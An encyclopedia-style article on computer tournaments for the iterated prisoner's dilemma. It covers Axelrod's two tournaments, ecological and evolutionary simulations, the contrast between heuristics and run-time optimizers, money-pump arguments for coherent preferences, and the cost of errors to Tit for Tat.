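# Computer tournaments and simulated ecologies of competing agents: which strategies win under selection

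## How computer tournaments work, and what would count as an optimizer

In game theory, a computer tournament is a contest in which programs play a game against one another for points. Each programmer decides in advance how their program will respond to anything an opponent might do. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, began the best-known series of these contests in 1979, and a very short program called Tit for Tat won both of his tournaments. Later researchers enlarged the contests, and many added a form of natural selection, in which programs that score well leave more copies and those that score badly die out. Since 2024, some of the players have been language models, the systems behind chatbots.

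Biologists and social scientists use these contests mostly to study how cooperation can survive among self-interested agents. Economists and decision theorists often model a successful agent as one that works out the consequences of its options and picks the best. Tournaments can also test whether such agents win, or whether short rules of thumb do just as well.

### The game

Most of the contests use the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Axelrod used and most later researchers kept, the points are these (the row player's first):

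| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The payoffs also make steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5 points per player a round.

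In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play many rounds, so a player who defects in one round can be punished in the next. A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play. If both players know which round is the last, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so a calculating player defects there. Cooperating in the round before then gains nothing, because the other player will defect in the final round anyway, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first.

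Organizers avoid this by leaving the end to chance. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rule Axelrod announced to his entrants, which gave each move a .00346 chance of being the last. The median match is then 200 moves and the mean about 289. The probability of continuing, *w*, must be high enough for cooperation to outscore defection, and how high depends on the opponent. Against Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, permanent defection scores 5 once and then 1 a round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Permanent cooperation scores 3/(1 − *w*), which is more whenever *w* exceeds one half. It outscores alternating between defection and cooperation only when *w* exceeds two thirds. Axelrod's rule put *w* above 0.99.

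Tournaments are usually round-robins, in which every entry plays every other, and sometimes a copy of itself. Entries are ranked by total or average points, not by matches won. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, find this an odd way to pick a champion, since soccer leagues do not rank teams by goals scored. When they re-ranked the entries in Axelrod's first tournament by matches won, Tit for Tat dropped from first place to last. Organizers also restrict what a program may know. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses rules from earlier tournaments, under which players do not know the length of a match, carry nothing over from one match to the next, and cannot identify or inspect an opponent.

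Some tournaments add noise, a small probability that an intended move comes out as its opposite. After one such error, two Tit for Tat players take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another error breaks the pattern.

### Three strategies, ten rounds

A field of three is enough to show how much the selection rule matters. Let Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat play ten-round matches without noise, each of them also meeting its own copy. The rows give the points that each strategy scores:

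| | vs Always Cooperate | vs Always Defect | vs Tit for Tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| **Always Defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 74 |
| **Tit for Tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 |

Always Defect wins the tournament because it scores 50 points against Always Cooperate. It scores only 14 against Tit for Tat, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

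Tit for Tat outscores nobody in this table, and it could not outscore any other opponent either. The two players' scores in a round differ only when one defects alone, which puts that player 5 points ahead for the round. Tit for Tat copies each of its opponent's defections one round later, so by the end it has defected as often as the opponent, or once less if the opponent defected in the final round. The match therefore ends level or with Tit for Tat exactly 5 points behind, as in the 14 to 9 above. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove more broadly that in every symmetric game with two players and two moves, Tit for Tat is "essentially unbeatable", even for very sophisticated opponents. This means it can lose a match, but not by much. If it wins a tournament, it does so through many high-scoring draws.

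### Adding selection

In an ecological simulation the tournament's scores decide how many copies of each strategy play next time. The open-source Axelrod library for the Python language, on which much recent research relies, builds one directly from the payoff matrix of a finished tournament. No new strategies appear; only the shares change. (A simulation that also produces new strategies, by mutation or recombination, is an evolutionary simulation.) If strategy *i* has share $x_i$ and earns $f_i$ on average against the current population, and the population as a whole averages $\bar f$, the next share is

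$$x_i' = x_i \, \frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

Start the three strategies at one third each. The arithmetic then gives:

| Rounds of reproduction | Shares (%): Cooperate / Defect / Tit for Tat | Average match score: Cooperate / Defect / Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 20.00 / 24.67 / 23.00 |
| 1 | 29.6 / 36.5 / 34.0 | 19.06 / 23.18 / 22.34 |
| 2 | 26.0 / 39.0 / 35.0 | 18.31 / 21.80 / 21.81 |
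| 4 | 20.0 / 41.3 / 38.7 | 17.62 / 19.55 / 21.33 |
| 10 | 13.5 / 20.6 / 66.0 | 23.83 / 18.02 / 25.68 |
| 18 | 13.8 / 0.9 / 85.2 | 29.72 / 18.94 / 29.80 |

After two rounds of reproduction, Tit for Tat takes the lead by less than two hundredths of a point. Always Defect had led because it exploited Always Cooperate, whose share of the population has fallen from a third to about a quarter. Always Defect still scores above the population average, so its share grows for two more rounds before collapsing. By the eighteenth round Always Defect, which won the tournament, has almost disappeared. Always Cooperate remains at about 14 per cent, because with the defectors gone it earns the same as Tit for Tat and selection no longer changes its share.

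A different starting mix can reverse this result. Without the cooperators, Tit for Tat outgrows Always Defect only if it starts with more than one seventeenth of the population. Below that share, its members meet each other too rarely to make up for what they lose to Always Defect in opening rounds.

In evolutionary theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly the whole population uses it, no rare newcomer with a different strategy can spread. If $E(I,J)$ is the score strategy $I$ gets against $J$, then $I$ is stable when, for every alternative $J$, either $E(I,I) > E(J,I)$, or $E(I,I) = E(J,I)$ and $E(I,J) > E(J,J)$.

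Of the three strategies, only Always Defect passes this test, because it scores 10 against itself while Tit for Tat scores 9 against it and Always Cooperate scores 0. Tit for Tat fails because Always Cooperate scores exactly as well against it as it does against itself. Always Defect is therefore the only evolutionarily stable strategy of the three, even though it died out when all three started with equal shares. Evolutionary stability concerns a population that has already settled on a strategy, and has no bearing on which strategy a mixed population will settle on.

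The share equation models an infinitely divisible population that changes without chance, while the Moran process models a finite population in which chance plays a part. In the version simulated in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017), every member plays every other member. The program then picks a parent with probability proportional to total payoff, and replaces a member chosen uniformly at random from the whole population with a copy of that parent. Without mutation, this repeats until every member has the same strategy. The probability that a given strategy takes over in this way is its fixation probability, which equals its starting share if it has neither an advantage nor a handicap.

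With the ten-round scores from above, a lone Tit for Tat player among nine Always Defect players at first averages 9 points a match against their 10.4. But if it gains one or two copies by chance, they start earning 30 points a match from each other. The standard formula for fixation probability gives it about a 17 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 10 per cent for a neutral strategy. A lone Always Defect player among nine Tit for Tat players has a 0.7 per cent chance. In checks by Knight and Harper's group, the formula matched simulation for deterministic strategies but did poorly for strategies that randomize, whose scores vary from match to match.

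Luck matters less as the population grows. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), which applies the Moran process to customers switching between queues, reports ten runs, each with 10,000 members and 50,000 steps. No strategy took over in any run, and the shares settled around the equilibrium of the replicator equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the share equation above.

### Heuristics, trained rules and run-time optimizers

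None of these procedures looks inside a program. Selection acts on scores, and quite different machinery can produce the same score.

A simple heuristic is a short, fixed rule that uses little information and makes no forecasts. Tit for Tat is the obvious example. In the Fortran code that Knight and colleagues recovered from Axelrod's second tournament, each strategy receives six inputs: the opponent's last move, its own last move, the turn number, both running scores and a random number. Tit for Tat's function returns the opponent's last move and ignores the other five inputs.

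A trained rule is also fixed by the time play begins, but an optimization process has set its parameters. The rule may be a lookup table, a small neural network or a finite-state machine (a set of internal states, each with instructions for the next move and the next state). Knight and colleagues' 2017 study describes training with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes variants of the parameters, scores them against a large collection of opponents, keeps the best and repeats. This typically takes fewer than 100 generations and some hours on an ordinary computer. When the group trained three machines for fixation probability instead of points, two of them developed a fixed opening sequence of moves by which copies recognize each other, which nobody had programmed. But a machine of this kind has no representation of fixation probability or points, which are used only during training to score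 the variants.

During a match, a run-time optimizer keeps a model of its opponent, predicts what each available move would lead to, and plays the move with the highest predicted payoff.

If the source code survives, reading it usually shows whether a program makes forecasts during play. It may not show whether a rule is a heuristic or the product of training, since training could also arrive at Tit for Tat. Telling those apart requires a record of how the author chose the parameters. If there is no readable code, an experimenter can change the game and watch how the program responds. For example, the experimenter could raise the reward for lone defection from 5 to 10 and tell the players. Alternating defection and cooperation against Tit for Tat would then average 5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. A run-time optimizer with a decent model of its opponent should switch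 to alternating. Tit for Tat would play as before, and so would a trained rule until someone retrained it.

The boundaries are not always clear. A run-time optimizer may rely on a trained model of its opponents, and many hand-written strategies keep a running estimate of how cooperative the other side is but never use it to compute a payoff.

### Coherence and the money pump

Coherence is a separate matter from all of this. An agent is coherent if its choices across different situations can all be described as maximizing the expected value of one utility function, a function that assigns a number to each outcome. In symbols, there is a single *u* such that the agent weakly prefers prospect *X* to prospect *Y* exactly when

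$$\sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome *o* under *X*. Four conditions on preferences suffice for this when prospects have finitely many possible outcomes. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two prospects. Transitivity requires that if it prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, it prefers *X* to *Z*. Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves their order alone. Continuity rules out an outcome so good or so bad that no probability, however small, could be traded against it.

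The usual argument for coherent preferences is the money-pump argument. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a candidate for a university post who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays more. The dean charges $20 for each switch to a preferred contract. After three switches, the candidate has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

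A candidate who foresees the whole sequence will stop trading partway round. This objection defeats the simple version, so the book rearranges the offers. The contracts are A (full), B (associate) and C (assistant). The candidate holds A and can pay a small fee now to keep it. If he declines, he is offered B, and if he declines that too, he is offered C. He reasons backwards. At the last step he would take C over A, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and paying to keep A. He prefers A to B by more than the fee, so his foresight leads him to pay for something he already had. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the same objection differently, by applying dominance reasoning to a modified set of trades.

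Philosophers still argue over how much this proves. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that critics have disputed both that cyclic preferences lead to exploitation and that exploitation shows irrationality, and that the classic argument covers only cycles, not other failures of transitivity. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a confusion about preference orderings*, identifies usually unstated assumptions, such as that an agent's past trades do not change what it wants next. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the approach but, for continuity, claims only an argument that is almost a money pump.

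An agent with cyclic preferences loses resources each time others lead it through a full cycle of trades. Where resources turn into offspring, such agents should become rarer, but only if other agents offer the trades in the right order and profit from them. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the only options are to cooperate or defect, so no opponent can offer contracts A, B and C in turn. A program with cyclic preferences about other things could therefore win every tournament of this kind.

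A high score in one game is weak evidence that a program is coherent, even if the program optimizes at run time. The same program might maximize points in the prisoner's dilemma but, in a market, repeatedly sell something and buy it back at a higher price. Finding a utility function that fits its moves in the one game doesn't help either, because one nearly always exists. If outcomes are described finely enough, any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function, so *Money-Pump Arguments* has to restrict which differences between outcomes may count.

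Coherence does not guarantee a high score either. Always Cooperate came last in the ten-round example, but against all three opponents it played exactly as an agent would if its only aim were to maximize its partner's points, which is a consistent goal. To show that a program is coherent, an experimenter would have to enter it in several different games in which the same outcomes recur, check its choices for cycles, fit one utility function to some of those choices, and test whether that function predicts the rest.

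## Axelrod's two tournaments, 1979 to 1984

Axelrod turned to tournaments because he could not learn from existing research how to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma well. Psychologists had run hundreds of experiments with the game, almost all on people new to it, and theorists mostly studied variants that removed the dilemma. Axelrod instead asked people who knew the game to write programs for it, as he describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The book revises two 1980 papers in which he reported the results.

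### The first tournament

Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs. Axelrod added Random, which cooperates or defects with equal probability, and had every program play every other and a copy of itself. Each match lasted exactly 200 moves, and the entrants knew this. Two programs that always cooperate with each other score 600 points each in a match, and two that always defect score 200 each. He ran the round-robin five times to average out luck.

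Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted Tit for Tat, the simplest of the fourteen programs, and it won with an average of 504 points a match. Most of the other entrants already knew it was good from a report on a preliminary tournament, in which it came second, and many tried to improve on it.

Not defecting first was the one property that distinguished the high-scoring entries from the rest. Axelrod calls programs with this property nice, and for this tournament he disregarded defections in the last couple of moves. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, averaging 472 to 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 points against each other, and there were enough of them to raise one another's averages well above the rest.

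An entry by Johann Joss, a Swiss mathematician, shows how much unprovoked defections could lower both players' scores. It played Tit for Tat, except that after the opponent cooperated, it defected one time in ten. In a match against Tit for Tat that Axelrod prints move by move, it first did this on move 6. Tit for Tat copied the defection on move 7, Joss's program copied that on move 8, and the two kept alternating defections. On move 25 Joss's program made another unprovoked defection, which started a second series of retaliations on the moves where each program had still been cooperating. Neither program cooperated after that. Joss's program won the match by 241 points to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

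### DOWNING, a program that calculated

The tenth-placed entry, DOWNING, was a run-time optimizer. It used a principle that Leslie Downing had proposed in 1975 to explain how people play the game in laboratories. (The capitals, which are Axelrod's, keep the program apart from the person.) The program keeps two running estimates: *p*, the probability that the opponent cooperates after DOWNING has cooperated, and *q*, the probability that it cooperates after DOWNING has defected. It then picks whatever would pay best in the long run if those estimates were right. With Axelrod's payoffs, the predicted averages per move are

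$$\text{cooperate: } 3p \qquad \text{defect: } 1+4q \qquad \text{alternate: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1+4p+3q)$$

Tit for Tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates (*p* = 1) and never after it defects (*q* = 0), so steady cooperation is the best play against it, earning 3 points a move compared with 2.5 for alternating and 1 for steady defection. Random cooperates half the time in either case, so steady defection is best, earning 3 points a move compared with 1.5 for steady cooperation. DOWNING scored 604 points against Random, more than any other entry. Tit for Tat, which answers each of Random's cooperative moves with one of its own, scored 441.

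DOWNING played its first few moves badly. Until it had data, it set both *p* and *q* to one half, which amounts to assuming that the opponent is Random, so it defected on move 1. It defected again on move 2 because the opponent had not yet replied to its first move. An opponent that retaliated defected on move 2, which brought *q* down to 0 and made cooperation look better than defection, so DOWNING cooperated on moves 3 and 4.

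From there the result depends on the opponent. Tit for Tat cooperates on move 4, *p* rises to 1, and the two cooperate to the end. An entry named after its author, Friedman, never cooperates again once its opponent has defected. Against that program, *p* falls to 0 and DOWNING defects for the remaining 196 moves. Working through the rule by hand gives 597 points each for DOWNING and Tit for Tat, and 202 for DOWNING to 207 for Friedman's program, which matches the tournament's published table. DOWNING and its own copy also scored 202 each when they played each other.

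Among the nice programs, only Tit for Tat and the runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, reacted in a way that led DOWNING back to cooperation. The other six lost hundreds of points to the resulting feuds. Axelrod therefore calls DOWNING a kingmaker, a program that does poorly itself but largely settles the order at the top. Rapoport and colleagues reprint the full table of scores, from which anyone can take DOWNING out and recalculate the averages:

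| Nice entry | Average score | Score against DOWNING | Average without DOWNING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 504 | 597 | 497.9 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 601 | 493.3 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 158 | 509.3 |
| Grofman | 482 | 309 | 494.9 |
| Shubik | 481 | 271 | 495.7 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 200 | 497.6 |
| Friedman | 473 | 207 | 492.5 |
| Davis | 472 | 194 | 491.6 |

Tit for Tat's victory depended on DOWNING, an optimizer with bad starting values. Without DOWNING, Nydegger's program wins by 11 points and Tit for Tat comes second. Graaskamp's entry was the only other kingmaker, and with both removed, Tit for Tat averages 490 points and finishes last of the eight.

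Axelrod also names three programs that would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted them. One is Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod had sent it to entrants as a sample program. Another is Look Ahead, the winner of the preliminary tournament, which searches through possible moves and replies as chess programs do. The third is DOWNING with starting values that assume a responsive opponent. Axelrod says that this version would have won by a large margin, which can be roughly estimated from the table. If it had earned 600 points with each nice entry and with its own copy, and the same as before with everyone else, it would have averaged about 551. Nydegger's program would have come second with about 515.

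The first tournament is poor evidence against strategies that calculate, because DOWNING's method of choosing moves was good enough to win, and two of the three programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat relied on prediction or search.

### The second tournament

Axelrod sent his analysis of the first tournament, including the three strategies that would have won if entered, to everyone who wanted to enter a second. He advertised in journals for users of small computers and received 62 entries from six countries. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Axelrod added Random, bringing the field to 63. Match lengths were now random and averaged 151 moves, so unbroken cooperation earned each player an average of 453 points.

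The rules allowed people to submit programs that others had written, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat. It won again, with 434.73 points. Danny Champion's program came second with 433.88, and Otto Borufsen's came third with 431.77.

Nice programs again tended to score higher in the second round. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice, including all of the top fifteen except the program in eighth place. Only one of the bottom fifteen was nice. Axelrod reports a correlation of .58 between niceness and score, which is substantial but leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), the paper on this round, stresses the pitfalls that particular kinds of program ran into, including the programs that would have won the first tournament.

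The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted Tit for Two Tats, which came 24th. Programs such as Tester, by David Gladstein, were much of the reason it ranked so low. Tester defects on the first move. If the opponent ever defects, Tester cooperates once and plays Tit for Tat from then on. If the opponent doesn't retaliate against the first defection, Tester cooperates on the next two moves and then defects on every other move. This pattern never includes two defections in a row, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliates. Tit for Two Tats scored about 227 points against Tester, and Tit for Tat scored 452.

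Two people, one of them Downing, submitted DOWNING with the optimistic starting values, and an eleven-year-old, Steve Newman, sent a slightly modified version. This program finished in the bottom half. Axelrod reports that all three versions kept cooperating with Tester because Tester cooperated just over half the time in return. That was enough because, under the program's formulas with a starting *q* of 0, cooperating beats both alternatives whenever *p* is above one half. A single defection would have made Tester cooperate for the rest of the match, earning the program 3 points a move instead of about 1.5. But the optimistic starting values, which would have won the first tournament, kept the program from ever defecting against Tester, so it had no data on how Tester would respond.

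Jonathan Pinkley's entry, Revised State Transition, which came 30th, was a more elaborate run-time optimizer. It estimated how likely the opponent was to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a move, then chose the play with the highest long-run payoff based on those estimates.

Axelrod concludes from such failures that a player in the prisoner's dilemma cannot treat the opponent as fixed, the way someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the weather, because the opponent reacts. Programs that maximized their score against a fixed model of the opponent often ended up in mutual defection, which their own moves had helped cause. The criticism is fair, though both DOWNING and Pinkley's entry did model how an opponent replies to the latest move. But neither could represent an opponent that changes its whole rule after one event, as Tester does after the first retaliation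 and Friedman's program does after the first defection. Nobody submitted a program with a better model of the opponent, which might have fixed this problem.

Programs designed to exploit others did not do well. Tester came 46th. Tranquilizer, by Craig Feathers, came 27th. It cooperated for the first dozen or two moves, then began to defect occasionally, on no more than a quarter of its moves as long as its average payoff held up. Each program outscored Tit for Tat against fewer than a third of the opponents. They gained points against easygoing programs but lost more in exchanges of defections with the rest.

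### Axelrod's explanation

According to Knight and colleagues, Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to five properties. It was nice, provocable (it retaliated after a defection), forgiving (it went back to cooperating once the opponent did), non-envious (it did not try to outscore the opponent) and simple.

The tournaments support niceness, retaliation and forgiveness to different degrees. The evidence for niceness comes from the scores of whole groups of programs, and the evidence for retaliation comes from how Tester and Tranquilizer exploited programs that were slow to respond. Forgiveness is supported by the first tournament, where permanent retaliation did poorly and Friedman's entry, which used it, came seventh of the eight nice programs. But the right amount of forgiveness changed between the tournaments, since Tit for Two Tats would have won the first and came 24th in the second.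 Axelrod concedes that the best level depends on the environment.

Axelrod also tested whether the second tournament's result depended on the mix of entries. In a regression, each program's scores against five of the others accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the final scores. Axelrod used these five as representatives of the field and worked out who would have won six hypothetical tournaments. Five of these each gave one representative five times its actual weight, and the other did the same for the part of the scores that the representatives didn't explain. Tit for Tat won all but the one that gave extra weight to Pinkley's optimizer. A program by Robert Leyland, which had come 49th in the real tournament, won that one. It cooperated at first and then tested how much it could defect without being punished, and it scored 90 points more against Pinkley's program than Tit for Tat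 did.

### A thousand generations

Axelrod used the ecological simulation to find out what would happen if people kept resubmitting the programs that did well and dropped the ones that did badly. He started all the second-round programs with equal shares, then updated the shares with the equation described earlier.

By the fifth generation the eleven lowest-ranked programs had shrunk to half their original share. By the fiftieth, the bottom third had almost disappeared, most of the middle third had begun to shrink, and the top third was still growing.

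Paul Harrington's program had come eighth, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice. It was a version of Tit for Tat that defected on move 37 whatever the opponent had done, and with growing probability after that. If the opponent retaliated at once, it stopped. In Knight and colleagues' reruns it cooperated on 80 per cent of its moves. For about 200 generations its share of the population rose along with Tit for Tat's, because it took points from weak programs that tolerated its defections. As these died out, its score fell. It had always lost points against programs that retaliated or learned from its behaviour. Pinkley's optimizer, for instance, eventually calculated that cooperating with it was not worthwhile. By the thousandth generation Harrington's program was extinct.

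Always Defect followed the same pattern in the earlier three-strategy example, but much faster. Harrington's program took longer because it defected less often and because its field of 63 contained many more programs to exploit.

Tit for Tat had the largest share throughout, and after a thousand generations it was still growing faster than any other program. This is better evidence for it than the tournament win, since by then most of its opponents were successful programs. But once the exploiters have gone, the surviving nice programs all earn close to 3 points a move from each other, so selection changes their shares very little. An ecological simulation also cannot produce new programs, such as an inventive exploiter that might have done well in generation 500.

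### Other formats and other entrants

Rapoport and colleagues also used the scores from the first tournament to test a different format. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, sent the top scorer of each group to a three-way final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for Tat reached the final most often, in 42.1 per cent of cases, but won only 11.0 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0 per cent and Stein and Rapoport's 24.8 per cent.

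Late defections decided those finals, as the scores show. Both of the more successful programs beat Tit for Tat by 600 points to 595. In each match, the players cooperated for 198 moves, then the program defected alone on the next move and both players defected on the last. The program would also have earned 600 points by cooperating to the end, so defecting late gained it nothing and lowered Tit for Tat's score by 5. In one of the finals that the paper describes, Stein and Rapoport's program beat Tit for Tat by 1,796 points to 1,795. The second tournament ruled out such timing by making match lengths unpredictable.

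The re-analysis is good evidence that the order among the nice programs came from the choice of format. It is much weaker evidence against niceness, because nice programs won 99.7 per cent of the two-stage tournaments.

Rapoport and colleagues also question Axelrod's payoffs, which are one of infinitely many sets that make a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone defector gained 200 points and the other player lost 200, with only 1 point each for mutual cooperation, one defection could wipe out everything earned in a long run of cooperation. They suspect that Tit for Tat would not win such a tournament. They did not run one, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

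Changing the entrants can have the same effect. Yamamoto (2024), in *Axelrod’s Round-Robin Contest in a Classroom Setting*, repeated the first tournament with strategies written by beginners in his laboratory. Tit for Tat did not win, but nice strategies did as well as they had in Axelrod's tournament.

### Running the second tournament again

Nobody can rerun the first tournament, because its code is lost. For the second, Knight and colleagues got the surviving Fortran to compile on modern machines, changing as little as possible, and called the original functions from a Python program. They also had to work out the length of one match. Axelrod reported that each pair played five matches averaging 151 moves, but he listed only four lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308), so the fifth must have been 156.

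Many of the entries make random choices, so the results vary from run to run, and Axelrod had published only one run. In 25,000 new runs, Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent, Borufsen's program (k42r in the code) about 31 per cent, and Harrington's about 2 per cent. Tit for Tat was therefore the most likely winner in 1980, but its victory was far from certain. It also had the best average score over the new runs, 2.878 points a move against k42r's 2.861.

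The program k42r is much more elaborate than Tit for Tat. It normally plays like Tit for Tat, but has extra routines for escaping mutual defection and the alternating retaliation that ruined Joss's match. Every 25 moves, it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the opponent seems random or mostly uncooperative. It is still a heuristic, because it never calculates the payoffs of its options.

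Champion's program, the runner-up in 1980, fell to twelfth in the reruns. Knight and colleagues used a corrected version, because the original code never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves and could begin a new match with the count from the last one. Whether this bug affected the original result is unknown, since Axelrod may have run each match separately. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, most of them by no more than three places.

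In the reruns, the programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves on average, and only those in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and written programs that resembled Tit for Tat or cooperated well with it.

Knight and colleagues added newcomers to Axelrod's field from a pool of 209 later strategies, in every possible combination of one to four. Tit for Tat still won most of these tournaments, taking 85 per cent with one newcomer, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. In a field of 272 strategies, where Axelrod's entrants were a minority, the best of them was k42r, which came only 16th. It also finished ahead of Tit for Tat in the original field with a 1 per cent error rate.

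### Whether simplicity won

Tit for Tat was the simplest entry in both tournaments, and it won both. But Axelrod found no significant difference in score between short and long programs in either tournament.

Axelrod's summary of Tit for Tat's strengths in his 1984 book has "clear" where the list of five has "simple", and more evidence supports "clear". DOWNING could learn within four moves that cooperating with Tit for Tat brought a higher score, because Tit for Tat's reply to each move was immediate and always the same. Most of the other nice programs gave DOWNING no such signal and lost hundreds of points as a result. Clarity helps only against opponents that adjust to what they observe, or whose authors wrote them with Tit for Tat in mind, as many did for the second tournament.

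Tit for Tat's simplicity also lowered its score against Random. A program designed to score as many points as possible against each opponent would stop cooperating with Random once it detected that its own moves made no difference. Tit for Tat cannot detect this, and its 441 points against Random were the lowest of the fifteen programs. It still won the first tournament, which had only one Random. If Axelrod had entered Random twice, the same table of scores would have given first place to Tideman and Chieruzzi's program, by 505 points to 501.

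## Errors, mutation and growing memory, 1987 to 1993

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments never made mistakes, and his ecological simulation could only change the shares of entries that people had already sent him. Between 1987 and 1993 researchers removed both restrictions. Most of the strategies that evolved in their simulations resembled Tit for Tat, but Tit for Tat did badly when players could make errors.

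### Breeding strategies against Axelrod's field

In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used a genetic algorithm, a search method that the computer scientist John Holland modelled on biological heredity. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, written as strings of symbols, and makes new ones by recombining and mutating the strings of the successful candidates.

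Each of Axelrod's strings encodes a strategy that remembers the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so three rounds have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and 64 genes, each a C or a D, give the move for each history. Six more genes supply an imaginary history of three rounds, which the strategy uses to look up its first moves. Tit for Tat has a C in the 32 genes for histories where the opponent has just cooperated and a D in the other 32. The 70 genes allow 2<sup>70</sup> strings, or about 10<sup>21</sup>, far too many to test one by one.

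Axelrod started with 20 random strings. Each played 151 moves against each of eight programs from the second tournament. Scores against these eight, when weighted, accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the tournament's results. A string with an average score mated once, a string one standard deviation above the average mated twice, and a string one standard deviation below did not mate. Each pair produced two offspring by exchanging segments, with about one mutation for every two offspring. A run lasted 50 generations, and Axelrod did 40 runs.

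In most runs, the strategies that evolved were close to Tit for Tat and made the same choice as it 95 per cent of the time. They kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, defected if the opponent then defected without provocation, and cooperated again once the opponent had.

In 11 runs, however, the median strategy scored at least 450 points, compared with 428 for Tit for Tat against the same eight programs. These strategies defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, then used the opponent's replies to work out which kind of program they were facing. They exploited one of the eight and returned to mutual cooperation with most of the others, though this approach reduced cooperation somewhat with two of them. No tournament entry had managed this, and it required breaking the rule against defecting first, which had separated the high scorers from the rest.

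Axelrod doubted that these strategies would do well elsewhere, because the eight opponents stayed in fixed proportions. In an ecological simulation, the exploited program would have become rarer, as the victims of Harrington's program did. He explained that most runs never found the better solution because an opening defection loses points unless the strategy already has genes that make use of the reply. A population that has settled on reciprocity therefore rarely develops the rest of the strategy. Recombination helped, since only 5 of 40 runs found such strategies when each offspring had a single parent.

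All the evolved strategies are trained rules, since even the ones that probe their opponents only look up moves in a table.

Axelrod also did ten runs in which the strings played one another. Cooperation fell at first, because few random strings respond to what the other player does, and defection is the best play against an unresponsive opponent. After ten or twenty generations, strings that reciprocated evolved, scored well with each other and spread. The runs lasted fifty generations, which was long enough to show cooperation rising but too short to show whether it would last.

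### What errors cost Tit for Tat

Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein had pointed out in 1984 that one mistake sets off the alternating retaliation between Tit for Tat players described earlier. Nowak and Sigmund (1988), in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, took up the point, arguing that real biological encounters are full of such errors. The next error ends the alternation, but not always for the better:

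| Current pattern | Average points a round | Pattern after one more error |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | Alternating defections |
| Alternating defections | 2.5 | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection, equally likely |
| Mutual defection | 1 | Alternating defections |

Every second pattern is therefore alternation, and the rest are split evenly between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Errors are equally likely in all three, so each pattern lasts equally long on average. The long-run score is

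$$\tfrac14 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2.5 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1 = 2.25$$

Two players who choose at random also average 2.25, because all four outcomes of a round are then equally likely. Sigmund, a mathematician at the University of Vienna, called this a terrible performance in an interview with Discover magazine.

When two Tit for Tat players sometimes make errors, their average score falls towards 2.25 points a move as the match gets longer, whatever the error rate. Rarer errors only slow the decline. If each player errs on 1 per cent of moves, the two still average about 2.52 over a match of 151 moves.

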